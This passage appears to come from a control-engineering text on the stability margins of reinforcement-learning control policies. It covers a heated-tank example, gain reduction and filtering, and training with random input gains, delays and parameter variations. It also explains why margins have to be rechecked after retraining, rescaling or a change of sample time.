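At 90 °C the policy's gain is too high. Halving the policy's deviation from the resting command of 50.1 kW raises the gain margin to 2.1, but leaves 20 per cent of a lasting disturbance uncorrected, up from 11 per cent. It also changes the other operating points. The policy could then command no more than about 90 kW, so with a load of 79.8 kW the tank would rest near 20 °C instead of 60 °C. An engineer could instead reduce the gain only near 90 °C, but a temperature-dependent scaling factor adds its own slope to the Jacobian.

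A low-pass filter reduces the gain at high frequencies but adds phase lag, so it suits a loop with a resonance well above its crossover frequency. In the tank, a filter with a 1-minute time constant lowers the largest stable loop gain from 8.50 to 7.07, which makes the loop unstable at 90 °C. A 21-minute time constant gives a gain margin of 2.0 but a phase margin of only 23°, so the loop still fails the margin requirement.

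Reducing the policy's gain and adding a filter are both riskier on a process that is unstable without control. The version of the tank with the model 2e^(−2s)/(10s − 1) needs a loop gain between 1 and 7.23 to be stable. Reducing the policy's gain moves the loop gain towards the lower limit, and a filter with a time constant of 1 minute lowers the upper limit to 5.21. If the time constant is 8 minutes or more, no constant gain stabilizes the process.

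Svedlund and colleagues measured how much speed is lost by keeping a margin when the model is incomplete. Their process is a servo motor with a main time constant of 1 and a small extra time constant that the controller does not account for. They compared two ways of learning a linear controller. One estimates a model from data and then calculates the controller, while the other, called model-free, learns the controller without a model. They started with a high penalty on control effort and lowered it until the peak of |S| or |T| reached its limit. They then recorded the rise time, which is the time the output takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value.

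| Ignored time constant | Rise time, model-based | Rise time, model-free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 23.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 54.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.15 | 71.9 |

An ignored lag a tenth as long as the main one made the model-based controller five times slower and the model-free one almost 250 times slower. Svedlund and colleagues adjusted only the effort penalty, so a better reward or policy might lose less speed. They also cite their earlier finding that low-pass filtering the states and control signals makes the learned controllers much less sensitive to ignored fast dynamics.

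### Retraining with a random gain at the process input

Venkataraman and Seiler raise the margin during training instead. They multiply each command by a random factor 1 + δ before it reaches the process, where δ is drawn uniformly between −b and b. With several commands, each gets its own independent factor. The training maximizes the expected reward over these factors as well as the usual noise, so a policy that works only at the nominal gain gets a low expected reward.

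In Doyle's example, adding more process noise makes the margins smaller, because such noise enters from outside and does not change the gain around the loop.

Venkataraman and Seiler trained linear policies on two processes with b = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On the first, Doyle's example, they repeated the training 20 times at each value of b. The disk margin and the cost both increased with b, so an engineer can use b to trade performance for robustness.

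The second process is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a rigid motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped vibration at 10 radians per second. The optimal controller has an LQG cost of 0.0072, but its disk margin guarantees stability only for gain changes of less than 1 per cent. The learned policy had six adjustable parameters and one state fewer than the optimal controller, so training could not reproduce that controller. In 25 training runs without perturbations, the cost was between 0.0075 and 0.0085, while the gain factor guaranteed by the disk margin ranged from 1.013 to 1.31 (0.1 to 2.3 dB). Policies with similar costs can therefore have very different margins, and an engineer with several trained policies can compare their margins before retraining. As with the first process, adding perturbations during training increased both the disk margin and the cost.

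The size of b does not directly set the margin. Even the largest value, 0.4, covers a gain increase of only 2.9 dB, so stability over that whole range would not establish a 6 dB margin. Venkataraman and Seiler mention drawing the factor from the range 1/m to m instead, which matches the disk margin's definition. For a 6 dB margin, m would be 2.

Their calculation used the exact long-run cost, which becomes infinite if the loop is unstable. Ordinary training uses finite runs, which may end before a slow instability has reduced the reward much. On the tank, with the gain 5 per cent above the limit, an oscillation takes about 130 minutes to grow tenfold, so it would barely reduce the reward in a one-hour run.

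Venkataraman and Seiler also considered changing the reward. In Doyle's example, a smaller penalty on deviations improves the margin, but they warn that such changes can be difficult or counter-intuitive on more complex problems.

### Other changes to the training

Training with random gains does not prepare a policy for extra delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, a 2026 survey, describes training that also randomizes the delay, its variation over time and the packet loss rate. This usually requires more training data, and the training ranges must cover the delays that occur in service.

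*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) describes a policy trained without delay and then deployed with a Smith predictor, which uses a process model to compensate for a known, constant delay. The predictor is part of the controller, so the margin calculation has to include it. The paper cautions against treating successful training as a stability certificate.

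Researchers also randomize physical parameters. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy for a simulated cart-pole also sets the time of its next control update. When the mass was 30 per cent lower than in the model, the average time between updates fell by 37 per cent. Training with the mass varied by up to ±40 per cent removed this sensitivity with negligible loss of nominal performance.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) randomized three motor parameters of a cart-pole by up to 5 per cent. The resulting controller succeeded in every simulation at the tested disturbance levels, but this case had no comparison run without randomization, so its benefit is unclear. Success at a few masses or disturbance levels also does not show how far the loop is from instability.

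Another option is to penalize the policy's slope during training. For the tank, the penalty could apply only where the local gain exceeds 2.1 kW per °C. A general penalty on large slopes would also weaken the policy at 120 °C, where it already does too little. On an unstable process, a general penalty could push the gain below the lower limit.

A penalty can also target instability directly. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (Schlaginhaufen, Wenk and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy for a loop with delay together with a second network, V, which acts as a Lyapunov function. With a delay, V does not have to fall all the time, so the penalty applies only when V is close to or above its recent maximum and is not falling fast enough. Zero penalty over a set of simulated runs does not guarantee stability from other starting conditions, so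 the policy still needs a margin check.

### Measuring again after a change

The engineer has to measure the margins again after any retraining, because even brief training can change whether a loop is stable. *React to Surprises* (2025) trained a neural network alongside a stabilizing base controller on Doyle's process. The best controller for that problem is very close to instability, and unstable policies were common during training in one of the designs. The version an engineer saves may therefore be unstable even if the versions before and after it are stable. A design with a built-in stability guarantee avoided unstable policies.

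The check should begin by rescanning the slope and recalculating the steady states. Retraining can move the steepest part of the policy to a temperature between the old operating points, and the old resting commands may no longer be correct.

Changing the input scaling has a similar effect, even with the same weights. In the earlier example, the normalizing standard deviation falls from 15 to 12 °C. This would raise the local gain at the tank controller's steepest point to about 5 kW per °C, above the limit of 4.25, so the loop would be unstable there.

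A new sample time changes the loop's delay and can also change the policy's own dynamics. If a policy that outputs changes in the action runs twice as often, it makes twice as many changes per minute, which doubles its integral gain. At that rate, a policy that compares the last two readings reacts half as strongly to the same rate of temperature change, because the readings are half as far apart in time. A faster controller can therefore have a smaller margin than the slower one it replaces, even though its sampling delay is shorter.
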